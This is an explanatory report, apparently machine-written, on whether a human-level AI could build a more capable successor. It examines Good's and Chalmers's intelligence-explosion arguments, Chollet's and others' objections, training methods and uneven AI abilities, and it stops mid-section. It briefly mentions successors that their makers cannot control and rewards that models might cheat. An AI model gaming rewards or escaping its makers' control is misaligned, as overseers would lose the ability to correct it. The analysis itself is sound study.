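# Whether a human-level AI with existing knowledge could build a more capable AI

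## The question and its terms

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) depend on the claim that a machine about as capable as a person could build one more capable than itself. The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for this in 1965, reasoning that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument with numbered premises. Sceptics reply that people have general intelligence and still could not build it directly. Defenders answer that a working machine is far easier to copy and extend than it was to invent. The two sides often mean different things by "human level", "build" and "more capable", and the claim is nearly trivial on some meanings and very doubtful on others.

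The question is whether a system S that matches people at intellectual work can produce a successor S′ that does tasks S cannot do, or does the same tasks better. S has the knowledge K that exists on the day it starts, and a budget B of time, money and compute (the amount of calculation available for training a model, running it or testing ideas on it).

K always includes published science. Whether it also includes the private know-how of AI companies makes a large difference, because outsiders know little about how those companies develop their most advanced models, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, notes. B belongs in the question because ability and opportunity are hard to separate. Even a gifted engineer can't train a large model without a data centre, for example. Chalmers treats the claim as one about capacity and sets aside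 obstacles that stop a system from using a capacity it has. He calls these obstacles "defeaters", and his examples include disasters and active prevention. He concedes that the line is blurry, since a lack of resources might be an unfavourable circumstance or might mean that the system never had the capacity.

Whether the system would want to build a successor is a separate question from whether it could. Chalmers counts disinclination among the defeaters, so a system could have the ability and never use it. The system doesn't need to have the wish itself, since a company can assign it the job.

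Showing that a human-level AI could build one more capable successor also leaves open whether improvement would continue. Chalmers gives the two steps separate premises. His "extension" premise leads from human level to something more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and his "amplification" premise leads from there to something far beyond. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It uses "recursive gain" for cases where a system helps to make a successor that is itself a more efficient improver, meaning that the successor needs less effort for the next step of similar size or gets further with the same resources. It reserves "recursive self-improvement" for gains that continue along a whole sequence of systems. A successor could easily be better at chemistry but no better at building AI. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this distinction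 to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of the 2000s on "seed AI", where self-improvement means a growing capacity to improve and not merely higher scores on tasks.

Answering yes also does not settle whether the result would be safe. A successor may be more capable even if its makers cannot control it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish what AI systems can do from what people can do to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They also warn that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not support the entire path.

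### How engineers make a current model

Engineers today build an AI by training it, rather than by writing out rules for how it should think. A large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a network of simple processing nodes arranged in layers. Each connection between nodes has a strength, called a weight, and the weights determine how the model behaves. Engineers design the network and then use a training procedure to find the weights.

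To build an AI model, developers and data workers first collect an enormous number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and put the rest into a form that the training software can read. The *International AI Safety Report* describes this work as labour-intensive, and the choices developers make here affect every later stage.

Pre-training comes next. The software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next fragment of a word). Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability p. The software charges a penalty L = −ln p, which is about 2.3 when p is 0.1 and about 0.7 when p is 0.5. It then works out, for every weight w in the network, whether a slightly larger value would raise or lower the penalty, and moves the weight a little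 in the helpful direction:

w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a step size that the engineers choose. One step barely changes the model, so developers repeat the process over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge and can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

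Post-training makes the base model useful. Engineers may train it further on examples from one domain, such as a collection of radiological images. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward sometimes reflects people's preferences between answers, and for mathematics and programming it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Engineers alternate between these techniques and testing until the results meet their specification, although good test results do not reliably predict how a model will perform in ordinary use. Finally, they combine the model with other software (a chat window, web access, programs that let it carry out a plan) to make a complete system. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

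People write a training recipe, which specifies the data, code, settings and order of steps used to train the model. They don't write in the rules of French grammar or a method for telling a cat from a dog. Hand-written rules did badly at such tasks for decades because people can do many things that they cannot explain. In an image model, the early layers learn to detect edges and the deeper layers learn to combine edges into shapes and faces, without engineers specifying either. In 2010, Chalmers doubted that writing an AI's program from scratch would be the successful route, though he did not rule out machine learning.

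Someone who builds an AI by training it needs a recipe that works and a way to check the result, but does not need a theory of intelligence. Nobody can tell from the recipe exactly what the finished model will be able to do. New abilities sometimes appear unpredictably, and researchers understand the inner workings of models poorly, so anyone trying to build a more capable model has to run experiments, which take compute and time.

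### Three readings of "human level"

The literature has no agreed standard of comparison for "human-level" AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting work, lists several very different targets: a machine that does most human professions at least as well as a typical person, one that matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, and one that automates all or nearly all of AI research and development. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" cannot define anything, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreement on which tasks to count. This is a fair objection to the phrase on its own, but specifying the people, tasks and tools answers much of it.

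Suppose a company has trained a model M. It gives M a year, a data centre as large as the one that produced M, the published literature, and M's own weights and training recipe. This is a generous reading of "existing knowledge", since a company would normally keep the recipe secret. Whether M can produce something better than itself depends on which humans M matches in ability, because that determines both M's skill as a builder and how capable its successor must be.

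Let M match a typical person. "Human-level" often means this in the literature on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with the breadth of human ability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a baseline sample of adults, representative of the population, who have at least finished upper secondary school. Most such adults could not fix the first error they met in running AI training code, even if they were given the code and a data centre. They could study, but not all of them would become able to do frontier research. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) observes that only a tiny subset of people can do cutting-edge research in quantum physics. M at this level might manage to follow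 written instructions for training a larger model with the existing method. If that worked, M would have produced a more capable successor, since the successor only has to surpass a median adult, but most of the credit would belong to the people who wrote the instructions. M could not build a more capable AI through its own research ability, and Chalmers does not need it to. His "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, but in his extension argument "we", the makers, improve the method.

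Now suppose M matches a top AI researcher at all desk work. One such researcher can find improvements to parts of a recipe, such as a better filter for the data or a reward that is harder to cheat, but making a leading model also takes data workers, chip specialists, testers and programmers. Given the whole recipe, M could try changes on small models, keep those that helped, and retrain. So M could plausibly improve an existing system, but probably could not invent one unaided. How likely M is to improve a system depends on how many experiments the budget allows and how much improvement one excellent researcher can find in a year.

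M can also be copied, which no human researcher can. Genewein and colleagues stress that computers can duplicate a program together with its memory, so a company with enough chips could run a thousand copies of M. These would not quite amount to a research field, because they would start with the same knowledge and presumably the same blind spots, while people in a field know different things and disagree. An AI could also replace only part of a researcher's work. AI Futures (2025), a forecasting group, uses the milestone "Automated Coder" for the full automation of coding, which takes up a large part of an AI researcher's day but doesn't include choosing what to try.

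Finally, suppose M matches the whole research field, including its tools and unwritten know-how. The field has a strong record of building more capable systems. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that leading systems pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine and write working software on request, none of which they could do reliably three years earlier. If M can do whatever the field does, it can produce the next model the field would have produced, so the answer seems to be yes by definition.

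M would have to build something more capable than itself, and M is assumed here to be as capable as the entire field. Each generation of models has been more capable than the one before, but none has yet matched the field in every part of its work, so this progress does not show that a builder can make something more capable than itself.

Tools add a risk of circularity. Genewein and colleagues note that people become more capable as their technology improves, and that they could in principle pass any test by first building a superintelligence and then letting it do the task. They therefore require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The whole-field reading needs a similar restriction, so M should be compared with the field as it is on the day M starts, with the tools it has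 then. Otherwise, "the field with its tools" could already include the power to build an AI more capable than the field, and a system that matches the field would have that power by definition, without any argument.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) still gives a reason to take this reading seriously. It treats self-improvement as a property of a research system made up of people, laboratories, compute, testing procedures and AI models, rather than of one isolated machine. That fits how companies develop AI. It also makes the original question less clear-cut, because the question is no longer whether the machine could build a better one but how much of the building it would do, which is a matter of degree.

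### Why real systems fit none of the readings

The imagined M is level: as good as its comparison group at everything, and no better. Real systems are nothing like that. Researchers call their abilities "jagged", and Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, show how one might measure the unevenness. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the average human score μ and divide by the spread σ of human scores:

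z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 0 is average for the comparison group, and a z of 1 is one standard deviation above it. On a 2025 American mathematics competition, people averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, a z of 1.99, which would put it in roughly the top 3% of the comparison group. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The same model scored 41%, a z of −1.02, which would put it in roughly the bottom 16%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, reached a z of 2.29 on the mathematics and 0.47 on the puzzles, moving from well below the human average on the puzzles to somewhat above it in one generation.

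Morris and colleagues offer these calculations, which cover only two tasks, as an illustration of method. The two scores also use different comparison groups, since the paper treats the people behind the mathematics baseline as experts. Individual people have uneven abilities too, so Morris and colleagues compare models with groups of people and call a model jagged only where its strengths and weaknesses differ from the usual human pattern.

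Broader tests also show uneven abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures AI against a well-educated adult, using psychological tests adapted to ten domains of ability. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with strong results in areas that rely on stored knowledge and a critical weakness in storing new long-term memories. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several systems, including two Gemini 3 models. Language, factual memory and social understanding were among the strongest. The weakest included object permanence (understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight) and planning and simulating actions. The overall level varied between systems, but the order of strengths and weaknesses stayed largely the same.

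An average hides this unevenness, and the failures are hard to predict. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes them as local and opaque, meaning that a model can answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. One possible explanation, presumed in *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), is that current models lack certain abilities people use to compensate for their weak spots, above all metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. A model may carry on as before even when feedback is available, whereas a procrastinating student who gets a bad mark works harder. Other causes could produce the same pattern.

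Because AI abilities are uneven, a system might match a typical person at nearly everything and still be unable to build a more capable successor, or it might be able to build one before it matches a typical person at everything. Research is a chain of different tasks, and a system that writes excellent code but does not notice that its experiment has gone wrong could waste a year of compute. Many other weaknesses hardly matter. AI research does not require housework, for example, which robots still did badly when the *International AI Safety Report* was published. Since current models already far exceed people at some tasks, Genewein and colleagues expect the first system that reaches the human median on all tasks to be superhuman at many of them.

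Chalmers restates his argument in terms of a particular capacity, such as programming ability, instead of a general measure of intelligence. He notes that a system well below human level overall could in principle start a chain of improvements if it had the right capacity. For real systems, then, the useful comparison is with people's performance on the specific tasks involved in making AI.

### What counts as building, and as more capable

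"Build" can mean designing a system from scratch, changing or enlarging an existing one, or copying one. Critics who say that people could not build general intelligence usually mean the first, while defenders who say that a working model is easy to extend mean the second.

| Sense of "build" | What the builder does | What must exist already | Gain to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design from nothing | Finds a way to produce intelligence and carries it out | General science and computers | Impossible to say in advance |
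| Modify | Changes part of a recipe or system: the data, the learning algorithm, the tools | A working recipe or model | Better or cheaper, if the change helps |
| Enlarge | Runs the same recipe with more weights, data or compute | A recipe that still works at larger sizes | Better, usually at higher cost |
| Copy | Duplicates the weights on further machines | The weights, and machines to run them | More numerous |

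Some cases are borderline. A system that rereads its own answer and corrects a mistake has not produced a successor, because that requires a lasting change. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls such a correction local improvement, and distinguishes it from changes that carry over into later use and from changes to the procedures that generate and judge future updates. Distillation, in which engineers train one model on the outputs of another, is more than copying because it creates new weights. But the student model learns to imitate its teacher, and the *International AI Safety Report* concludes that distillation cannot directly advance the best existing abilities.

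Adding a tool is another awkward case. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools, and admit that, oddly, a person with a calculator would then count as more intelligent. If a human-level system gave its successor a better search engine without changing the weights, the successor could do tasks that the original could not. Under the definition used here, the successor would be a more capable system produced by modification, though the improvement would impress few people who debate this question.

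"More capable" also conflates gains in quality, speed, cost and number. Chalmers stipulates that greater speed with no other relevant change does not count as greater intelligence. Yampolskiy reports a scheme by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which distinguishes a superintelligence that works like a faster human, one that works like a group of humans, and one that does what humans cannot. A successor that solves the same problems ten times faster, at a tenth of the price, or in ten thousand copies is not in itself more capable, though it may change the world more than a slightly cleverer machine would.

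The separation is imperfect, because one kind of gain can lead to another. Current "reasoning" models work through a problem in explicit steps before they answer, and they solve harder problems when they have more compute. A model that costs a tenth as much to run can take ten times as many steps for the same money, so it may solve problems that the older model could not solve on that budget. Speed matters when there is a deadline. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which must identify a hazard in time as well as correctly. The number of copies can matter for the same reason, since many copies can divide a task that would take one copy too long. Genewein and colleagues allow that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances working in parallel.

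A comparison between S and S′ has to state how many copies of each are running, for how long, and on how much compute. A larger model that gives better answers but costs ten times as much to run is both more capable and more expensive. If a thousand copies of S together outperform one copy, the gain comes from their number, and S has not yet built anything better than itself. If those copies then train a model that outperforms S when one copy of each is compared, they have built a more capable AI.

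## The argument that a human-level system could build a better one

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This argument does not cover a machine that only equals the best human designers, because it starts with one that already far surpasses them.

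Some notation from Chalmers helps to show why. He writes G for some measurable ability and G′(x) for the highest level of G that x is able to give to a system it creates. Let h stand for the people who built a machine m. Since they did build it, its ability cannot exceed the most they can create:

G(m) ≤ G′(h)

If m is a better designer than its makers, it can create systems of higher G than they can, so G′(m) > G′(h). It follows that G′(m) > G(m), which means that m can create something better than itself. If m is only as good a designer as its makers, we get

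G′(m) = G′(h) ≥ G(m)

and the last sign allows the two sides to be equal. Such a machine could build another like itself, because its makers could. It could build a better one only if they could have done so too, that is, if m was not already the best they were able to make. An argument that starts from human level needs this as an extra premise.

Good came closer to the human-level case in two other works. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report of a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) wrote that people could have a machine design a better one once it was "good enough", but he did not say how good that is. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) supposed that engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the expense, they could probably match a human baby, and for a small percentage more, they could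 match "the baby Newton and better". They would then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. This machine is at human level or slightly above, but the human it is compared with is Newton, and its makers teach it what they know about how they built it.

In 1965 Good also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because human brains are easier to make in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine at double the cost. He did not derive the factor of two. His remark also concerns what people could build with a bigger budget, without any help from the ordinary machine.

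### The human-level version

A version of the argument that starts from equality looks like this:

1. Designing AI systems is intellectual work that people do.
2. A human-level system can do the intellectual work that people do.
3. The methods by which people made the human-level system, carried further, yield a more capable system.
4. Therefore a human-level system can build a system more capable than itself.

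"People" has to mean the same thing in the first two premises. People do design AI systems, but the leading systems come from large organisations, and typical adults do not design AI. If the human-level system only matches a typical adult, the two premises do not imply that it could design AI. If it matches a top AI researcher, they imply that it could do that researcher's share of the work. They imply that it could do all of the work only if it matches the whole field.

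The meaning of "human level" affects the claim that the methods can go further, even though that claim is about the methods and not who applies them, because the successor has to outperform the system that built it. If that system matches a typical adult, many people already exceed it, so we know that a more capable mind is possible. If it matches the entire research field, we have no example of a mind that exceeds it. A stronger reading of "human level" therefore makes it easier to believe that the system can do the design work, but harder to believe that the methods can produce something better. The most useful reading is probably a top researcher, because a system at that level can do real design work and its successor has to outperform one excellent person rather than thousands of them.

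The conclusion also assumes that the system can do the kind of work needed to take the method further. It may be able to do some of that work, such as finding a better learning algorithm, but other parts, such as buying ten times as many chips, are not intellectual work.

### Extendible methods

Chalmers gives the most careful defence of the idea that the methods used to build a human-level AI could be extended to build a more capable one. He describes three stages: "AI" (at least average human level), "AI+" (beyond the most intelligent human) and "AI++" (at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse). He expects each stage to lead to the next within decades unless something prevents it.

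The step from AI to AI+ relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that "can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems". He argues that if people produce AI, they will use an extendible method, that they will soon be able to extend it, and that extending it will yield AI+. In his view, the last two claims follow from the definition, so only the first needs further support.

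This seems too quick. AI as Chalmers defines it need only match an average human, while AI+ must surpass the most intelligent one. A method could be easy to improve, and yield a more intelligent system each time, and still reach its limit somewhere between an average person and Einstein. By Chalmers's account, the computer scientist Drew McDermott raised a related objection in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012), that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that the step from AI to AI+ does not need unlimited extension and that "small finite extendibility is enough". That is right if the aim is only a successor somewhat better than the system that built it, but it is not obviously right for AI+, because an AI that starts at the human average must first cross the whole upper half of human ability.

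Some ways of making intelligence are not extendible. Biological reproduction is the standard way to make human-level intelligence, and getting better at it does not produce geniuses, although genetic engineering might change that. Chalmers's other doubtful case is brain emulation, in which engineers simulate a brain neuron by neuron. Even a perfect simulation of an average brain would have only average intelligence. Good noted in 1959 that it may be possible to copy the brain's structure without understanding it. Someone who did so would have a working mind but would not know how to improve it. Chalmers replies that emulation could still help indirectly. Emulated researchers might run on faster hardware or in large clusters, and engineers could alter the emulations or use them to study how brains work. But some other method would then have to produce the further gains in intelligence.

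A method might also stop just above human level. Chalmers considers whether human intelligence might be close to the highest possible level, whether it might be a local peak with no easy path upwards, and whether humans might be able to create a system as intelligent as themselves but no more so. He finds none of these very plausible, and thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound. Good took the worry a little more seriously in 1962. He suggested that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise well, as businesses and countries can be when they grow too large, and that this might explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are. He preferred other explanations, one of which is that the human head is about as big as it can be without making the body top-heavy, a limit that would not apply to a computer.

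Today's training methods have been extendible so far. Chalmers expected that if machine learning produced an AI, people would soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process. Developers of language models have done both repeatedly, and successive models have been more capable. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute, describe part of the gain. It is less accurate to call the methods "easily" extendible, given what a leading system costs to build.

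A method that has improved AI up to roughly human level also may not keep improving it past that point. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting mostly human-written text, and the gains might shrink as the model approaches the best thinking in that text. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check has no such obvious limit, because a program can pass its tests whether or not any person could have written it. AI research allows this kind of check, since researchers can train a model with a new recipe and see whether it does better. But the check is slow and expensive, and the tests may not measure the abilities that matter.

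### What a builder needs besides intelligence

Building an AI also takes chips, electricity, experiments and an organisation that can pay for them, so ability alone will not produce a successor. Chalmers acknowledges that most feedback loops in nature slow or stop for lack of resources, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+.

The argument also depends on how many systems there are. If a company with 1,000 researchers acquires one system as capable as one of them, its research staff grows by 0.1%. The company may well produce a better model the following year, but it would have done so anyway. A single researcher could not have built the system, and the system would face the same problem if it worked alone. The AI researcher François Chollet makes a related objection, that no individual human brain has designed an intelligence greater than itself.

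In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel address part of this problem by requiring a more capable machine, one that can understand its own design and compete with the best human intellects. If the machine were only smart enough to be a general household servant, they expect growth would continue as usual, because the depth and speed of human thinking would still limit the research. They say the explosion would start when a sufficiently qualified system "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory".

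Loosemore and Goertzel reasonably require the system to have top-level research ability. Their requirement that it understand itself suits a machine that engineers design part by part better than it suits a trained network. A system could improve models as today's developers do, by changing the training recipe and testing the result, even if it had no idea how its own weights produce its answers. Requiring a system that can already do top-level AI research also means assuming much of what a sceptic would dispute. Loosemore and Goertzel say they are leaving aside whether anyone can build such a system.

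They then consider a list of possible bottlenecks from the futurist Anders Sandberg. They admit considerable uncertainty about one of these, the slowness of experiments. But they argue that laboratories today are short of good scientists, and that if the world had twice as many, some of them would surely find faster ways to run experiments. They say it would be a strange coincidence if research had reached the limits of scientific talent and of experimental speed at the same time.

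The argument makes it likely that a supply of excellent researchers would speed experiments up somewhat, but it doesn't show by how much. The way companies budget also makes the coincidence less surprising. A company pays for researchers and chips out of one budget, and a sensible company shifts money between them until an extra dollar would help about equally on either. It will then be short of both, so extra researchers will soon be waiting for chips.

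Loosemore and Goertzel give two answers to the problem of software complexity. First, they think a system that understands its own software as well as a person does could improve it well beyond what people have managed, partly because it could connect directly to programming tools. Second, the system could leave its software alone and develop faster hardware, so their case does not depend on the first answer. But speed alone does not make a system more capable, so the second answer does not support the claim that a human-level system could build a more capable AI.

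They doubt that a lone human inventor could outpace teams working on the same problem, and a single machine no better than that inventor would presumably do no better. Their case therefore seems to depend on their proposal to copy the machine, which could turn one expert system into a community of experts as soon as there was hardware to run the copies. If each copy needed a world-class supercomputer, they expect the early stages to be slow, because engineers might build hundreds of such machines in a couple of years but not a million.

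### Objections from Chalmers's commentators

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to Chalmers's article, and he answered many of them in *The Singularity: A Reply*. Several critics doubted that human-level AI will arrive at all, but this report takes its arrival as given. Others raised points relevant to what such a system could do.

In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) wrote that the argument proves "both too much and too little", because if the reasoning were right, the singularity would already exist. As Chalmers reports the objection, it draws on Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. If superintelligent beings are likely to arise, they will probably run many simulated worlds, and most minds like ours will be inside one. Prinz added that the beings running our world would probably destroy us before we became a threat. Chalmers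 replies that they would have little reason to, since they would probably leave most simulations unobserved and collect statistics at the end, and could find ways to keep such worlds from endangering them. Prinz also suggested that disease, weapons or environmental damage might finish us first. Chalmers accepts that possibility, since he claims only that superintelligence will come if nothing of the kind intervenes. The exchange has little bearing on whether a human-level system could build a better one, because every disaster in it would prevent people or machines from using such an ability.

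Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, objected more directly that designing a system with greater than human intelligence requires complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of thinking. Chalmers replied that engineers could emulate a brain by brute force and work out the theory later by experimenting on the emulation, and that artificial evolution or machine learning might take a route quite unlike human thought. Later events have favoured Chalmers on this point, because developers have trained models that outperform most people at some tasks even though nobody has a complete psychology of thinking.

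The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary AI can never lead to AI++, because an ordinary computer can never create a machine that computes things no ordinary computer can. Chalmers's best reply is that greater intelligence does not require a different class of computation. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein might all belong to the same class, which may also include systems much more intelligent than Einstein. Chalmers adds that this limit applies only to what a computer can create from its own resources and digital inputs. A machine that can observe and manipulate physical processes might assemble a device that it could not simulate.

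Three commentators feared that AI would lack something essential to human intelligence: understanding for Susan Greenfield, embodiment for Francis Heylighen and culture for Chris Nunn. Chalmers replied that the argument does not equate intelligence with information processing. If a body and a culture are necessary, engineers can give the system a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems. This is a fair answer to a claim of impossibility, but it makes the system that builds the successor larger and more expensive than one trained model. Daniel Dennett complained that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too centred on humans. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. The worry is even less serious for building AI, because the successor only has to be better at specified tasks.

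The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion was true but too weak to matter, since human intelligence is rising anyway. Intelligence test scores have risen by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and culture develops too. Chalmers pointed out that this rate adds up to 90 points in 300 years, which might at best bring people to the level of AI+ and nowhere near AI++. Hanson's remark is still a useful reminder that the human level to which machines are compared changes over time.

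A teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley challenged the argument with a parallel one about teaching. A "superteacher" is a teacher whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Few people would believe this, though the argument has the same form as Good's. Chalmers replies that no simple extension of teacher training obviously yields a superteacher, that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better teachers, and that the limits of the brain would probably slow the process down. A defender of the argument about AI can say that AI design differs in these respects. For example, an AI engineer can give the next model more weights, but a teacher cannot give a pupil more neurons. If that is the relevant difference, Good's argument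 depends mostly on the method being extendible and much less on design being an intellectual activity.

### Three possible conclusions

"A human-level system could build a better one" can mean that the system could contribute to a successor, do all the work alone, or do the work faster than people. The argument supports the first claim quite well. A system that matches good researchers at some of their tasks can take over those tasks, and if the method still has room for improvement, the people and the system together can improve it. This conclusion is modest, though, because the same people might have built the successor without the system.

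To do all the work alone, the system would need every skill that goes into a leading model and its own supply of compute. It would have these if it matched the whole field, not just one top researcher. But the method would then have to extend beyond the whole field's ability, and nobody has yet shown that it does.

None of the premises is about speed, so the claim that the system could work faster than people needs separate support. Chalmers traces one argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and human-level AIs do that work on the latest computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. However many doublings there are, the total never exceeds four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4). Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop the process at some point.

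The calculation also assumes that the full two years are spent thinking, which faster computers would speed up. Suppose instead that 18 months are spent thinking and 6 waiting for experiments that faster thinking can't shorten. A system that thinks ten times as fast as people would then finish in 1.8 + 6 = 7.8 months, about three times as fast as people would. A human-level system that thinks at human speed would still take two years.

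## The argument from human failure to build general intelligence

Good and Chalmers argue from what a good designer of machines could do. Sceptics often answer by pointing to what people have failed to do. Billions of people have had general intelligence, and none of them has built a mind better than their own, so it would be strange if a machine no cleverer than a person could. The argument has five steps:

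1. People have general intelligence.
2. No person has designed an intelligence greater than their own.
3. So general intelligence is not enough to design a greater one.
4. A human-level AI would have general intelligence and no other relevant advantage.
5. So a human-level AI could not design an intelligence greater than its own.

The argument works only if a human-level AI would have no advantage over people beyond general intelligence, though sceptics rarely say so. If general intelligence is not enough to build general intelligence, a builder needs something else, which the AI might have. The dispute is therefore mostly about what people have lacked, such as colleagues, computers, a method that works, or the ability to alter their own minds.

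### Chollet's version

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, gave the best-known version of this argument in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued against the idea that a "seed AI" slightly better than people at solving problems would set off an intelligence explosion. Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018) quotes his central claim, that a single human brain cannot design a greater intelligence than itself. He calls this "a purely empirical statement", because none of the billions of people who have lived has done so.

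Chollet supports the claim by arguing that all intelligence is specialised, and that human intelligence is specialised "in the problem of being human". He doubts that a newborn human brain placed in the body of an octopus would learn to control it, or even survive more than a few days. He also says that children who grow up in the wild can no longer acquire language when they return to human culture. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. On this view, a brain achieves little without a suitable body, upbringing and set of problems, so improving the brain alone would not help much.

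Chollet also argues from IQ scores. People with an IQ of 130 tend to do better in life than people with an IQ of 70, but he sees no evidence that people with an IQ of 170 have more impact in their fields than those with 130. The physicist Richard Feynman, for example, reported a score of 126. Chollet infers that our surroundings now limit what we achieve more than our brains do.

Chollet expects civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI, using books, computers, mathematics and the work of countless people over a very long time. He then asks whether those AIs could develop AI greater than themselves, and answers "No, no more than any of us can." In his view, they would join civilisation, which would use them to keep extending what AI can do.

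This claim is much narrower than the title of his essay suggests. Chollet accepts that a civilisation containing AI systems will build better ones, but denies that any one system could do so alone. If "human-level" means matching the whole research field, his view seems to allow that such a system could build a better one, though he expects bottlenecks to keep progress slow.

He restated his view in a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *François Chollet*. He called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but said it doesn't usually lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. His example was science, where scientists build better instruments and computers and then use them to do more science. He said science consumes exponentially more resources while its output grows only linearly. As evidence, he described work by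 Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of past discoveries, and the ratings showed no acceleration over the last century or so.

In the same interview, Chollet conceded that ability at one specific category of task could probably grow exponentially to some extent. AI research might well be such a category, and in Chalmers's restated argument, growth in that one capacity could be enough to start a chain of better systems.

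His more recent work is about what intelligence consists of. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. An AI with skill but little intelligence, in his sense, might rerun a known training recipe at larger scale but be unable to invent a new one. Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026) reports that he was trying to work out how to build intelligence from first principles. That is consistent with the 2017 essay, since a researcher with a laboratory and modern computers draws on the rest of civilisation.

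### One mind and a civilisation

Other sceptics share Chollet's view that people achieve most things collectively. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole, not in individuals. De Vries quotes this claim in *Until Its Time Comes* and mostly agrees with it. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, describes Chiang's target as the fear that programs will design ever better versions of themselves. Even if Chiang is right that this process would not continue indefinitely, a program could still build one better version.

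The web developer Maciej Cegłowski makes the point with the television comedy *Gilligan's Island* in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his site Idle Words. In the show, a brilliant professor stranded with a few other castaways makes a radio out of coconuts, but the group cannot build a boat. Cegłowski adds that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to start making microchips again.

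Unlike a person stranded on a desert island, an AI would start in a data centre, with chips, electricity and software already in place. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies AI risk, points out that such a system could start with all the knowledge people have accumulated and could share whatever it learned with copies of itself. This is a good answer if the AI lacks knowledge, but a weaker one if it lacks a chip factory, which nobody can copy like a file.

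The engineer Ramez Naam goes further and says that superhuman intelligences already exist. In a 2010 article quoted in Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* (2020), he describes large groups of people who use software and online stores of knowledge to do things that no individual could. Intel, for example, uses teams of people and computers to design its chips. The new chips make the computers faster, which lets them run better simulations and take over more of the design of the next chips. This is a feedback loop, but Naam says that growth at Intel and Google slowed as the companies became larger.

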